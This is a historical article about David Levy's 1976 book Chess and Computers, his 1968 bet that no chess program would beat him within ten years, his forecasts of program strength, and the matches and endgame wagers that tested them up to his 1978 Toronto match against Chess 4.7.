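# David Levy's Chess and Computers (1976) and its forecasts of how strong chess programs would become

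## The book, the bet and the chess programs of the mid-1970s

*Chess and Computers* (1976) is a short book by David Levy, a British chess master, about how computer programs played chess and how well. Chess programs had existed since the 1950s and by the time Levy wrote they had their own tournaments, but none could give a strong human player a serious match. In 1968 Levy had bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. In the 1970s he forecast that programs would stay below his level for much longer than that. He put dates and money on his expectations, and programs were later rated on the same scale as people, so his forecasts can be checked.

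### Levy in 1976

Levy, a Londoner born in 1945, learned the moves at eight and went to Scotland to study at the University of St Andrews. McGowan's *David Neil Lawrence Levy*, written for the national federation, records that he won the Scottish championship in 1968, shared the title in 1975 and played in every Scottish team at the Chess Olympiad, the world team event, from 1968 onwards. In the autumn of 1969 he played at Praia da Rocha in Portugal in a zonal, the first stage of qualifying for the world championship, and was unbeaten, according to Chess Scotland's *Praia da Rocha 1969*. The result made him an International Master (IM), the title below grandmaster awarded by the world chess federation, FIDE. A player normally needed three very good results to become an IM, but a special rule gave the title at once to anyone who scored two thirds of the points in a zonal. Levy reached that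 score with a ten-minute draw in the last round, as he told the computer scientist Monty Newborn in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006).

After university, Levy worked in the computer science department at Glasgow, where he taught undergraduates to program in Algol, and for a time he considered doing a doctorate on chess programming. In 1971 he became a professional chess writer and began directing the annual tournament for chess programs that Newborn had started in New York in 1970 under the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society of computer scientists. After the 1973 tournament, in a hotel bar in Atlanta, Levy suggested to Newborn and to Ben Mittman of Northwestern University that they hold a world championship. The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) funded the event, which took place in Stockholm the next summer.

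### The bet

Levy made the bet before he earned his title. In August 1968 Donald Michie, who ran the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh University, invited him to a workshop on artificial intelligence. At a party there, Levy won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the leading figures in the field. McCarthy replied that he might not be strong enough to beat Levy, but that a program would be within ten years. Levy was the reigning Scottish champion, and in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) he recalled his reaction to hearing this from an "inexpert player". He offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. Michie, who was sitting nearby, asked to take half of McCarthy's side of the bet, and McCarthy kept the other half.

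A few weeks before the bet, Levy had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok had written in the early 1960s, which was on show at an IFIP congress in Edinburgh. Still, he was risking £500, more than half his annual salary of £895. He told Newborn that he had chosen the figure arbitrarily and hadn't expected McCarthy to accept.

The stake grew as other people heard of it. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) learned of the bet at another of Michie's workshops, probably in 1969, and said that he would bet on five years rather than ten. Levy told him that this would be unfair on him, and Papert came in for £250 on the original ten. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had written a program called COKO with Dennis Cooper, added another £250 at one of the ACM tournaments, in 1971 or later. That made £1,000. Around 1974 Michie telephoned Levy and asked to double his own share to £500,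 which brought the total to £1,250. He wanted a side bet as well: if Levy lost, it would be to a program that Michie had developed or helped to develop. Levy took both. (The same number appears in his written account in another sense, since he valued the first £500 at $1,250.)

Levy and McCarthy shook hands on a bet that Levy would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978. They never put the terms in writing, so no document set the number of games in a match or the playing conditions. Most of the surviving information about the bet comes from Levy, who wrote about it often. In 2005 he gave several of the dates from memory, qualifying them with "I think". The AI pioneer Allen Newell had no share in the bet, though some later accounts, including Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, name him as the other party instead of McCarthy.

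### The book

Computer Science Press of Potomac, Maryland, published *Chess and Computers* (1976) in the United States, and Batsford published it in Britain. It has 145 pages, the last six of them a bibliography. Levy wrote it for readers who understood something about chess and nothing about computers, though he hoped that people who knew both subjects would find enough in it. He also argues in the preface that the subject has practical value, because if computers could learn to play such games well, the techniques for judging future positions would help with other problems of long-range planning.

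The 1976 book is easiest to find in *All About Chess and Computers* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), subtitled *Chess and Computers and More Chess and Computers*. The volume contains the book and its 1980 sequel, seven chapters each. Levy does not seem to have updated the 1976 text for the reissue. In the chapter *Computer Chess Tournaments*, he still counts seven events for programs "at the time of writing", the latest in 1974, although many more had taken place by 1982.

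The book is mostly chronological. *Chess Machines* covers two attempts from before computers. The more notorious was the Automaton Chessplayer, which Baron von Kempelen first exhibited in Vienna in 1770 with a human player inside it. The next chapter explains how computers play chess. *The Early History of Computer Chess* opens with a paper that Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories read in New York on 9 March 1949. Levy still found many of its ideas in the programs of his own day. *The Modern Era of Computer Chess* starts with Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt, then an undergraduate, began at MIT in November 1966. After covering the tournaments, Levy assessed the state of the art in *Current Research and Future Prospects*.

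The seventh chapter, *Stop Press*, is a joke, but it helps to date the rest of the book. In it, Levy treats an April Fool by Martin Gardner, a columnist for *Scientific American*, as real news with grave implications for his bet. Gardner's invented discoveries, published in the April 1975 issue, included a chess program that had found the advance of the king's rook's pawn to be very probably a winning first move for White, according to Baker's *An April Fools' Day to Remember*. Levy says that he has tried to reach one Richard Pinkleaf, whose name looks like a play on Greenblatt's, to make an offer for his program. He also writes that the typescript was already with the publishers when the report appeared. Since he counts five of the yearly ACM tournaments, and the fifth was held in 1974, he must have finished the main text around the winter of 1974–75. His judgements therefore do not take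 account of evidence from the last year or more before the book's publication in 1976.

Robert Filman, a computer scientist and former student of McCarthy's, reviewed the sequel in 1981. In the review's Czech translation, *Počítače a šach* (Filman, 1983), he calls the first volume a good book, notable for its introduction to the history of chess machines and programs, and recommends it to anyone who wants to study the standard search method in more detail.

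### How a program chose a move

A chess program of the 1970s began by listing every legal move in the current position. For each move it listed the opponent's legal replies, then its own replies to those, and so on. Programmers measure the depth of this search in ply, where one ply is one move by one side. The tree of possible continuations grows far too fast for any computer to follow it to the end of the game, so the program had to stop somewhere and score the positions it had reached, using a formula called an evaluation function. Material (the number and value of each side's pieces) counted most, while factors such as piece mobility, pawn structure and control of squares counted less.

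The program then worked backwards from those numbers. For example, a program might have two moves to choose from and search two ply. After the first move, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −1 to the program. After the second move, the replies lead to +1 and 0. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so the first move is worth −1 and the second 0, and the program plays the second. In a deeper search, this method, called minimax, takes the highest number at every level where the program is to move and the lowest at every level where the opponent is.

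The number of positions a chess program must examine grows rapidly with the depth of its search. Regan puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at between 30 and 40. With 35, a search of two ply ends in 1,225 positions, one of four ply in about 1.5 million, and one of six ply in about 1.8 billion. A shortcut called alpha-beta avoids much of this work and still arrives at the same move. Once one reply shows that a move is worse than another the program has examined, the program skips the remaining replies because they cannot change its choice. At best, this cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root, reducing 1.5 million to a few thousand. Even with alpha-beta, each further ply still multiplied the work.

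Shannon had seen two ways of dealing with this. His type A program examines all legal moves to a set depth, which later writers called brute-force search. His type B program searches selectively, following only a few promising moves at each level, so it can look further ahead along those lines. Selective search is closer to what people do. Filman cites psychological studies in which even the best grandmasters considered only about a hundred positions for a move. But the program needs time to decide which moves to follow, and chess is so tactical that wrongly discarding one move can lose the game. In 1981 Filman wrote that almost all the good programs were type A.

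Brute-force search also misses whatever lies just beyond its last ply. Suppose a program could give up a rook and force mate soon after the opponent takes it. A two-ply search covers only the offer of the rook and its capture. The program then applies its evaluation function to a position in which it is missing a rook, gives the move a very poor score, and plays something else.

Programmers had a partial remedy, which also went back to Shannon. If the last move was a capture or a check, they extended the search past its normal depth until the position was quiet enough to evaluate. This helped with short tactical sequences but did little for plans that took ten or fifteen moves to mature, because the only strategic knowledge in these programs was in the evaluation function, such as a small bonus for a safe king or for control of particular squares. Filman remarked that one of the strongest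 programs of the late 1970s did not plan at all.

### Measuring playing strength

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number set so that the difference between two players predicts how they will score against each other. The United States Chess Federation (USCF) used the system first, and FIDE adopted it around 1970. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the share of the points that the player should expect, counting a draw as half a point, is

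expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equally rated players have D = 0 and each expect half the points. A player rated 200 points above the opponent expects 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76 of a point per game, which is roughly four and a half points from six games.

Levy estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher than international ones. His own international rating was 2380 in 1971, according to Regan, and OlimpBase's *Levy, David Neil Lawrence* lists it as 2350 in 1972 and 2320 in both 1974 and 1976. These were good ratings for a national champion of a small chess country, but well below those of the world's best players, such as Bobby Fischer, whose highest was 2785.

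The programs had started far below this level, as Mac Hack VI's early results show. In its first tournament, early in 1967, it drew one game and lost four, for a USCF rating of 1243. Two events later it won two games and lost two, for a performance rating of 1640. Subtracting the 150 points Levy used to convert USCF ratings to international ones gives about 1490, some 830 below his own rating in 1976. With that gap, the formula predicts that the program would score less than one point in a hundred games against him. The conversion is rough and four games are a small sample, but no reasonable correction would have made the program a serious opponent for Levy.

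### The standard of play

In 1972 the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* matched a serious chess program from Moscow against its readers. The program needed a catchy name for the match, its co-author Mikhail Donskoy recalled on computer-museum.ru, and it was called Kaissa, after the goddess of chess. Kaissa drew with White and lost with Black. Two years earlier Boris Spassky, then world champion, had also drawn with White against the paper's readers, but he won with Black. Half a point from two games was respectable for a program, although nobody could say what rating the readers deserved as a team.

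Few people in the West knew anything about Kaissa when it entered the first World Computer Chess Championship, held in Stockholm from 5 to 8 August 1974. Its moves came by telephone from Moscow, and Hans Berliner, an American chess programmer and former world correspondence champion, worried that a grandmaster might be in the room there. Levy, the tournament director, arranged for a British employee of ICL, which made the computer, to sit in the machine room during the games. Thirteen programs played four rounds, and Kaissa won all its games. The final table in Game AI Forum's *1st World Computer Chess Championship* lists three American and Canadian programs a point behind: Chaos, Ribbit and Chess 4.0, which David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote at Northwestern University.

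A tournament among programs ranks them against each other but does not measure how well they play. Levy had a low opinion of the play in Stockholm. He wrote that it was "not outstandingly better" than that of Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, or even of the one that Alan Turing had worked through by hand because he had no computer to run it on. Levy acknowledged that programs now made gross tactical blunders less often, but he considered their progress in strategy over two decades negligible.

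Levy tested this himself before the book was out. On 19 October 1975, at the ACM's conference in Minneapolis, he played twelve programs at once, each of which took about three minutes a move. He beat ten of them, including Newborn's Ostrich, which had a chance to take the lead after Levy's weak 25th move but lost on move 50. The other two games went on well past midnight. Chess 4.4 and the University of Waterloo's Treefrog were both ahead but could not find a plan to win, and the games were drawn. A simultaneous display makes the opponents look stronger, since the master has only a fraction of the usual time for each game. In *David vs. 12 Goliaths*, Newborn (1977) still thought that Levy might be safe for ten years in a proper match, but added a warning to "beware". These programs were better than the ones on which Levy had based his book.

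Chess 4.0 was an earlier version of one of the two programs that drew in Minneapolis. In 1973 and 1974 it had reached a USCF rating above the average tournament player's, but the average tournament player is much weaker than an International Master.

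## What Levy forecast, and his reasons

By 1974 the best programs played better than the average tournament player, but Levy did not expect any program to become an International Master before 2000. He published that forecast in the American magazine *Chess Life and Review* in December 1973. He had already estimated the strength of programs in a paper from about 1971, and assessed them again in the 1976 book.

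### The optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon (1998) recalled in an email that he made the prediction at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America, and that he and Allen Newell published it in *Operations Research* the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's reasons. One computer was designing small electric motors, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon thought research was moving fast enough for a computer to progress from there to world champion in a decade.

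The chess programs of the time were very weak. At Los Alamos, Paul Stein, Stanislaw Ulam and their colleagues programmed the MANIAC computer to play on a six-by-six board without bishops, so that it could look two moves ahead for each side (four ply) in a reasonable time. The small board roughly halved the number of legal moves at each turn, which left about one-sixteenth as many lines to search. Even so, a move took about ten minutes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess*. The program beat a beginner but lost to Martin Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician who started without his queen. When the group published its results in 1957, it too was optimistic about the future of computer chess.

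Simon's ten-year deadline for a program to become world champion passed in 1967, when Mac Hack VI earned a rating of 1243 in its first tournament. The following summer, McCarthy told Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. This forecast allowed programmers another decade and set a much easier target, since Levy was the Scottish champion. Levy still thought it was nonsense. In a Computer History Museum oral history, he said that McCarthy had great confidence in his science but did not realise "how difficult it is to play chess". Papert was even more optimistic. He probably offered his five-year bet in 1969, in which case he would have lost it in 1974.

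Chess players disagreed about how strong programs would become. The chess historian Edward Winter has collected some of their forecasts in *Chess and computers*, a web page with the same title as Levy's book. In a discussion on Moscow television around the start of 1963, the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh estimated that scientists would need about 35 years to design a machine that could compete with masters and even grandmasters. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, compared chess with music and said that a machine could never play chess better than a man. David Bronstein guessed that people and machines would have separate championships by 2000.

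In the same year two American writers, I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg, expected people to keep the world title "for centuries to come", unless someone built "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain". But Bobby Fischer wrote in a magazine column of August 1968, the month of Levy's bet, that a computer could eventually become champion, since it "can't be as hard as getting a man on the moon". He hoped it would not happen in his lifetime.

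### The 1971 ratings

Levy's paper "Computer Chess: A Case Study on the CDC 6600" appeared in *Machine Intelligence 6*, part of the series that grew out of Michie's workshops. The CDC 6600 had been the fastest computer in the world for much of the 1960s. Levy rated the program at about 1750, himself at 2380 and the world champion at 2700. His figure for himself is close to his international rating at the time, so he probably meant all three as international ratings.

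On those figures, the program was rated 630 points below Levy, almost twice as far as Levy was below the world champion. Under the Elo formula, the program would score on average one point in about 39 games against Levy, while Levy would score one in about seven against the champion. If Levy took the 1750 from the American scale, the program was really about 780 points below him and would score only one point in about 90 games.

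The estimate of 1750 was probably generous. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, put the best programs at Stockholm in 1974 just above 1600 on the USCF scale. That is about 150 points below his figure of three years earlier, or about 300 below if the earlier figure was on the international scale. Programs probably had not become weaker. They had played so few games against rated people that an expert could easily be wrong by a couple of hundred points, but an error of that size would not have brought a program near Levy's strength in either year.

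Levy also thought computer chess would advance only as fast as the hardware did unless people made a concerted effort. He advised programmers to work with strong players.

Some strong players had begun to work on chess programs. Berliner, the former correspondence champion, entered his own program in the first ACM tournament in 1970. According to the chess software company ChessBase, he was the first strong player to write a chess program, and it was the first program of any kind he had written. *An Advice-Taking Chess Computer* (Zobrist, 1973), published in *Scientific American* six months before Levy's forecast, described the first machine that could take lessons from a master.

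The programmers were also learning from each other. Levy told the Computer History Museum that they talked during games and between rounds at the yearly ACM tournaments, and went home knowing how others had solved the same problems. Looking back in 2005, he considered this the main reason programs had improved steadily from year to year. The concerted effort he wanted was therefore already partly under way in 1973, when he wrote that the subject had made no conceptual progress.

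### The forecasts of December 1973

Levy made four forecasts near the end of the *Chess Life and Review* article, "Computer Chess: Past, Present and Future". Each can be checked separately.

| Forecast | Date | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Levy will win his bet | End of August 1978 | A program beats him in a match by then |
| He would also win if the bet ran for ten more years | End of August 1988 | A program beats him in a match by then |
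| No program will gain the International Master title this century | The turn of the century | A program earns the title, or the results that would earn it |
| An electronic world champion is science fiction | None | A program wins the title, or beats the champion in a match |

Levy was more confident about some of these forecasts than others. He wrote that he would "clearly" win in 1978, and he was just as definite about the ten extra years. He was only "tempted to speculate" about the International Master title and the world championship, in a sentence that *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, from Afflictor, quotes. His reason for speculating was a "lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades". The same two decades of evidence had to support forecasts covering five years, fifteen, about twenty-six, and an unlimited time. It is reasonable to expect a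 slow field to stay slow for five years, but the evidence is much weaker support for the claim about the world champion, which has no date and so could only be proved wrong.

The forecast about the title is also open to interpretation. FIDE gives its titles to people, and it could have turned down a program that had all the necessary results. Simon had allowed for this with his remark about the rules, but Levy did not. Levy was arguing about how well programs could play, so the fair reading is that no program would play as well as an International Master. He was rated 2350 in 1972 and 2320 in 1974. By his conversion, a program at his level would have an American rating of around 2500.

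A program could have won the longer bet partly because Levy had become a weaker player. He would be 43 in August 1988, and his rating was already falling. The forecast about the title does not have this weakness, since the standard for an International Master did not depend on how well he played.

### The book

Levy finished the main text of *Chess and Computers* around the winter of 1974–75, about a year after the article. The only major new evidence in between was the Stockholm championship. It is unclear whether he repeated the forecast about 2000 in the book, so the article is the only safe source for it.

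Levy was more cautious when writing about the future. In the preface, which the bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces, he leaves open whether computers will ever play games like chess well, saying that the techniques will be useful elsewhere "if it proves possible". Near its start, the chapter on future prospects in the reissue by Levy and Newborn includes a remark by Boris Spassky, who thought that computers would probably be able to help chess players. When a game was adjourned overnight, the players had to analyse the position before resuming, and Spassky said that he was a little lazy and needed a good computer for this. Levy concluded that man was still master "for the moment".

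This is milder than calling an electronic world champion science fiction, but it doesn't show that Levy had changed his mind. "For the moment" could mean five years or fifty. Around 1974 he had let Michie double his share of the bet, and he remembered being "still supremely confident" then. He would have had little reason to risk another £250 with four years to go if he had begun to doubt his forecast.

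### The argument from lack of progress

Levy argued in the book that programs were a long way from master strength, based on his low opinion of the play at Stockholm. He reasoned that a master needs strategic ideas, and that programs had acquired almost none in twenty years.

Levy's comparison of the Stockholm programs with Bernstein's of 1957 is hard to check. Bernstein's program, which considered seven plausible moves at each of four ply, never had a rating, so Levy was judging the quality of the moves by eye. He was well qualified to do so, but a master notices clumsy plans even in games won by the player who made them, so his judgment may not match the results. The ratings available from 1967 onward support him. Mac Hack VI had a performance rating of 1640 in one tournament that year, and Levy's later estimate for the best programs at Stockholm was about the same. Four games are not much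 to go on, but they give no sign of rapid progress in between.

Levy gave too little weight to his own point that programs now made fewer gross blunders. Most games between ordinary players are decided when somebody loses a piece or overlooks a mate. A program that stops making these mistakes will win many more games and gain rating points even if it cannot plan. In a 1979 interview with *Omni* magazine, part of which Afflictor reprints, Levy divided chess into tactics (captures, checks and direct threats) and strategy (the slow improvement of a position). He said programs were "really very powerful" at tactics because they calculated deeply and accurately. The spectacular sacrifices that impressed spectators were the easiest moves for a program to find.

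In that interview he also gave a different account of Stockholm. The interviewer asked when he had first felt that programs were getting somewhere, and Levy named that tournament. He had been commenting on a game for the audience when he saw that an American program could sacrifice a piece for a better position, with no immediate way to win the material back. He said he would be very surprised if the program made the sacrifice, and it did. Levy called this "the first really significant jump" he had seen in computer chess.

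This is hard to reconcile with Levy's description of strategic progress as "negligible", written within months of the same event. By 1979 he had played several serious games against programs, and the sacrifice may have looked more important in hindsight. It was also only one move. A program can choose such a sacrifice because its formula happens to give more points for active pieces and an exposed enemy king than for the lost piece, and the same formula may lead to a serious mistake in the next game. The book's verdict is probably the better guide to what Levy believed in 1974, but he had seen at least one piece of evidence against it.

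The most doubtful step in Levy's argument is the assumption that a master-strength program would need strategic ideas like a person's. He had good reasons for it, since every master until then had been human, and masters plainly did not play by calculating everything. He told *Omni* that a top program might examine two million positions for a move and a master perhaps fifty.

Levy gave the example of a game in which Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, was in check and could move his king either to the corner or towards the centre. Most players would have chosen the corner without much thought, since it is safer. Tal moved towards the centre because he expected an endgame in which the king would be needed there, and he later won that endgame by a single move. Levy argued that Tal could not have found this move by looking ten or even twenty moves ahead.

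That is good evidence about how Tal chose his move, but it doesn't show that a program must choose moves in the same way to reach Tal's level, let alone Levy's. A program can also do without some strategic ideas if it searches deeply enough. Suppose a player has a weak pawn that the opponent can win by force in eight ply. A program that searches nine ply will find the loss by calculation, but one that searches five ply needs a rule that such pawns are weak, or it will drift into the position.

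Levy described to *Omni* a failing of search called the horizon effect. Suppose a program searches four moves ahead and is certain to lose a knight. Giving up a pawn first may delay that loss until just beyond the fourth move, where the search can't find it, so the program gives up the pawn. It will still lose the knight, and on later moves it may give up more material to delay the loss again. A faster computer can search further ahead, but the problem remains, which is a point in favour of Levy's view that programs needed better ideas.

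By the time he reviewed one of Newborn's books many years later, McCarthy had come to agree with Levy about what programs lacked (the SWI-Prolog website reproduces the review). People often divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse each part before considering how they interact. McCarthy wrote that chess programs looked only at the whole board, and that computer power made up for the inefficiency. He thought that people would play chess on a board of 8 squares by 32 almost as well as ordinary chess, but that programs would have too many moves to consider to search deeply. On this view, Levy was right that programs had no humanlike concepts, but the ordinary board is small enough for a fast computer to manage without them. Marsland and Björnsson (1997), in *From MiniMax to Manhattan*, also describe computer chess as very different from human thinking,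 and note that researchers put more effort into search than into knowledge.

### How far hardware could go

Levy had allowed for this outcome in 1971, when he wrote that computer chess would otherwise advance only as fast as the hardware. That statement puts no limit on how strong a program could become on a fast enough computer, although it sounds pessimistic. How strong the program would become depends on how many rating points it gains from each extra ply it searches.

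By a rough calculation, the year in which the program would match Levy depends heavily on how many rating points an extra ply is worth. With 35 legal moves in a position and alpha-beta working at its best, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.9, the square root of 35. The calculation uses Levy's gap of 630 points between the program and himself, and assumes that computers double in speed every two years and the program is otherwise unchanged. If one more ply is worth 200 points, the program needs about three more to match him, and a computer about 270 times as fast, which would arrive around 1987. If a ply is worth only 100 points, the program needs about six more and a computer some 73,000 times as fast, which would not arrive until around 2003.

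With the higher value, better hardware alone would bring a program up to Levy's 1971 strength before the longer bet expired and well before the end of the century. With the lower value, his forecasts for 1988 and 2000 would both hold, even though the programs would have the same strategic ideas in either case.

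## The wagers and matches that tested him by 1978

Levy lost the first serious test of his views on chess programs, a side bet about a single endgame. It came due at the end of 1975, more than two and a half years before his bet with McCarthy did.

### The endgame bets

At the 1974 ACM tournament in San Diego, Levy told the programmers of Chaos that within a year they would not be able to make a computer correctly play a common ending, king, rook and pawn against king and rook, and they bet him $100 that they could. The program would have to win with the pawn whenever a win was possible, and draw without it whenever the position was a draw. A year later they paid him and admitted that the task was so hard that they hadn't started, according to Levy's recollections in Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*.

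Levy had meanwhile made the same bet on a visit to Moscow in December 1974, with Vladimir Arlazarov, who had helped write the program Kaissa. Levy joked that he did not want to corrupt Arlazarov with cash, so he proposed to take twelve bottles of vodka if he won and give twelve bottles of Scotch if he lost. The deadline was the end of 1975, and the arbiter was the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh, a leading expert on endgames. Levy suggested that Averbakh defend two or three positions that the program ought to win, and then try to beat it from two or three that it ought to draw.

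Early in 1976 Levy learned by telegram from Moscow that Averbakh had successfully examined Kaissa on 27 December. Levy reported that he had lost the bet in a passage of *Chess and Computers* that Chessprogramming wiki quotes from pages 132 and 133. He must have added it about a year after he finished the main text. In a 1988 anthology he misremembered the bet as dating from the 1977 world championship for programs in Toronto, but Averbakh had already published an article about it in a Soviet magazine in 1976.

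The Moscow team won by working out the whole endgame in advance. The two kings and two rooks can each stand on 64 squares and the pawn on 48, which gives at most about 800 million arrangements, or twice that counting whose turn it is. Many of these are illegal or mirror images of others, so a large computer of the 1970s could handle the rest. The standard method starts from positions whose result is certain, such as checkmate, and works backwards. A position is won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The computer goes through the list repeatedly until it can label no more positions, and those left over are draws. During a game the program only has to look up the result of each possible move.

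Levy's argument about strategy did not apply to a program with a complete table of the ending. A program that searched only a few moves ahead would play aimlessly in an ending where a win can take dozens of moves, but a complete table has no such limit, so the program needs no strategic ideas to compensate. The method could not have helped anyone beat Levy in a full game, because each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about 60. The lost Scotch wager therefore has little bearing on his forecasts for 1978 or 2000, but it does count against the assumption behind them, that a program must understand chess somewhat as a master does to play as well as one.

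Ken Thompson, the Bell Laboratories programmer who co-created the Unix operating system, was also at the San Diego tournament. In 2005 he recalled Levy saying in the bar that computers could not play even simple endgames and never would, and that he was an expert on rook and pawn against rook. Thompson went to his room, calculated the number of positions and decided that a computer could solve the ending completely. When he told Levy the next day, Levy objected that it would take too many ply. Thompson answered that his method was "ply independent", meaning that the length of the win did not matter, but Levy still dismissed it. Thompson went home and, by his own account, worked on endgames for about ten years, producing the databases that carry his name. He was recalling a conversation from thirty years earlier, and the "never" he attributed to Levy is stronger than the one-year limit in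 the bets. In both the bets and the story, though, Levy thought the ending was out of reach when two groups of programmers could already see how to solve it.

### Matches before Toronto

Two months before Averbakh's examination, Levy had won ten games and drawn two in his simultaneous display in Minneapolis. He was lucky to draw both. Against Chess 4.4, he was a knight down with a pawn one step from queening, and Newborn judged in *Summary of the ACM Sixth U.S. Computer Chess Championship* that he would probably have lost if the program had played the best moves. On move 50 against Treefrog, he left a rook where the program could take it, but the program could not force a win afterwards.

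Because the program Sortie did not play, Slate and Atkin's program played on two of the twelve boards in the display. It lost to Levy on Northwestern's own CDC 6400 and drew with him on the faster CDC Cyber 175. One would expect these results if speed made the program stronger, but one game on each machine is weak evidence.

Chess 4.5's results against people then improved quickly. Frey (1983), in *Second Appendix CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6*, found its rating of about 1800 in early 1976 unimpressive by world standards and no evidence that a machine would soon be champion. By March 1977 the program had played 16 games in three human tournaments, won two of the events, including the Minnesota Open, and reached a USCF rating of 2070. The press release *Chess match* (Carnegie-Mellon University, 1977) attributed this to careful refinement of known techniques and a very fast computer. By that account,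 Levy was still right that the field had made little conceptual progress, but the program had gained about 270 points in roughly a year without it.

The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as writing that he had seen no point in a formal challenge before 1977 because no program was good enough. He then decided it was time to defend his bet. Michie, who was spending the term at Carnegie-Mellon in Pittsburgh, invited him to play Chess 4.5 there on 1 April. The rules favoured Levy because he would get a second game if he lost or drew the first, but the program would not get one if it lost.

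The press release gave Levy's rating as 2375, which must be an international figure. Levy's conversion makes this about 2525 on the American scale, 455 points above the program. Under the Elo formula, the weaker player would be expected to score about 7% against an opponent rated that much higher. Berliner, who provided the commentary, put the program's chances at about one in ten. He thought its tactics were of grandmaster quality but its long-term planning was mediocre.

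Levy had prepared for the program's habit of exchanging knights in the Sicilian Defence, his favourite opening with Black. White often has a knight in the centre facing a black knight, and strong players avoid exchanging them because Black recaptures with a pawn and gets an open file for an attack. The program favoured the exchange because it left Black with an isolated pawn, which its formula treated as a weakness. Levy told *Omni*, in an interview reprinted by Afflictor, that he deliberately played an inferior move early on to take the program out of its stored openings. The program exchanged the knights as he had hoped, and he won.

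Levy beat the other challengers just as easily. In August 1977 Chess 4.6 won the second world championship for programs in Toronto, where sixteen entries from eight countries took part and Levy gave the commentary, as Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) reported. On 17 December Levy played Kaissa, the previous champion, and won the first game, which made the second unnecessary. When Newborn interviewed him in 2005, Levy did not think he had ever played a match against Kaissa, but Newborn remembered one at McGill University in Montreal. A 1978 report in BYTE, a computer magazine, confirms that they played. It lists Kaissa among the programs Levy had beaten in a series of two-game matches, along with Duke University's Duchess and Greenblatt's program at MIT.

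Levy played the MIT match, against Mac Hack, in August 1978, shortly before the bet expired. He won 2–0, though he later remembered playing only one game. None of these opponents had tested him much, and most of the experts who gathered for the final match expected him to win it in three games.

### The match in Toronto

On 26 August 1978, Levy began a six-game match against Chess 4.7 at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. He needed three points to avoid losing his bet. He wore a dinner suit and sat in a soundproof glass booth beside three bowling lanes and a fencing display. The program ran on a Control Data Cyber 176 in Minnesota, connected by telephone to an electronic chessboard. Magnetic switches under the squares detected Levy's moves, and lights showed him the program's replies.

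The moves of all five games, collected in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*, show that Levy won 3½–1½ and drew the first game. BYTE's reporter, who helped install the computer link, gives the same score. Some published accounts give the score as 4½–1½ and place the draw in the second game. The match ended without a sixth game because Levy had already won, and the higher figure may come from counting the unplayed game as a win for him.

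| Game | Levy's colour | Length in moves | Result | Match score, Levy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 64 | Draw | ½–½ |
| 2 | Black | 37 | Levy won | 1½–½ |
| 3 | White | 42 | Levy won | 2½–½ |
| 4 | Black | 56 | Chess 4.7 won | 2½–1½ |
| 5 | White | 43 | Levy won | 3½–1½ |

Only the first two games fell within the ten years. Play resumed on 2 September after a six-day break, and by then the bet had expired with Levy in the lead. Strictly speaking, he had won it before the third game, but everyone seems to have treated the whole match as the test.

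Levy planned to exploit how few moves ahead the program could look. He checked each of his moves for tactical tricks over the next three, five or perhaps seven moves. After ruling those out, he manoeuvred towards positions too far ahead for any search to reach, and many of his moves looked pointless at the time. Writing that November, Levy (1978) called this "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully". He waited for the program to weaken its own position, which it did sooner or later because it had no plan.

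In the first game against Chess 4.7, Levy spent more than eight minutes on his twelfth move before deciding to attack a knight with a pawn. The program kept calculating while he thought, and found that it could give up the knight for a pawn and start a winning attack. Its operators said it had no definite plan when it moved the knight there a move earlier. Levy had underestimated the sacrifice, and said afterwards that he would have resigned at once against a human master. He played on because he trusted that he could outplay the program in the endgame. It reached an ending three pawns ahead but failed to make progress, and the game was drawn on move 64.

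The botched ending was the kind of planning failure that Levy had described in his book. He had expected such failures to keep programs far below master level, but a single good calculation had given this program a position it would have won against him with ordinary skill in the ending.

Levy did much better in the second game, winning in 37 moves. He chose the Sicilian, and the program exchanged knights on its eighth move, as its predecessor had done in Pittsburgh 17 months earlier. Levy recaptured with a pawn and put a rook on the open file with his next move. In the third game he exchanged queens early, lined up both rooks on one file and advanced a pawn to within a square of queening. Familiarity with the program clearly helped him, and an equally strong master who had never studied it might have found the match harder.

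With 2½ points from three games, Levy needed only one more draw. He could have kept to the same strategy, but he was curious whether he could beat the program at tactics. He chose the Latvian Gambit, in which Black offers a pawn on the second move and takes serious risks with his king. He had been playing it in the street at night with Josef Smolij, a local speed-chess player who called it the "Smash-Crash" and taught it for 50 cents a lesson. According to BYTE, Levy decided to use it only hours before the game.

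The program exchanged queens on move 8 and kept an extra pawn. Levy brought both rooks to the edge of the board to attack the white king, but the program defended and then exchanged his attacking pieces. On move 47 the masters watching believed it was about to lose material, but they had all missed that it could give check with its bishop. Nine moves later Levy could not stop its pawns and resigned. BYTE called this the first computer victory over a master under tournament conditions. Smolij complained that the gambit was meant for use against people, not machines.

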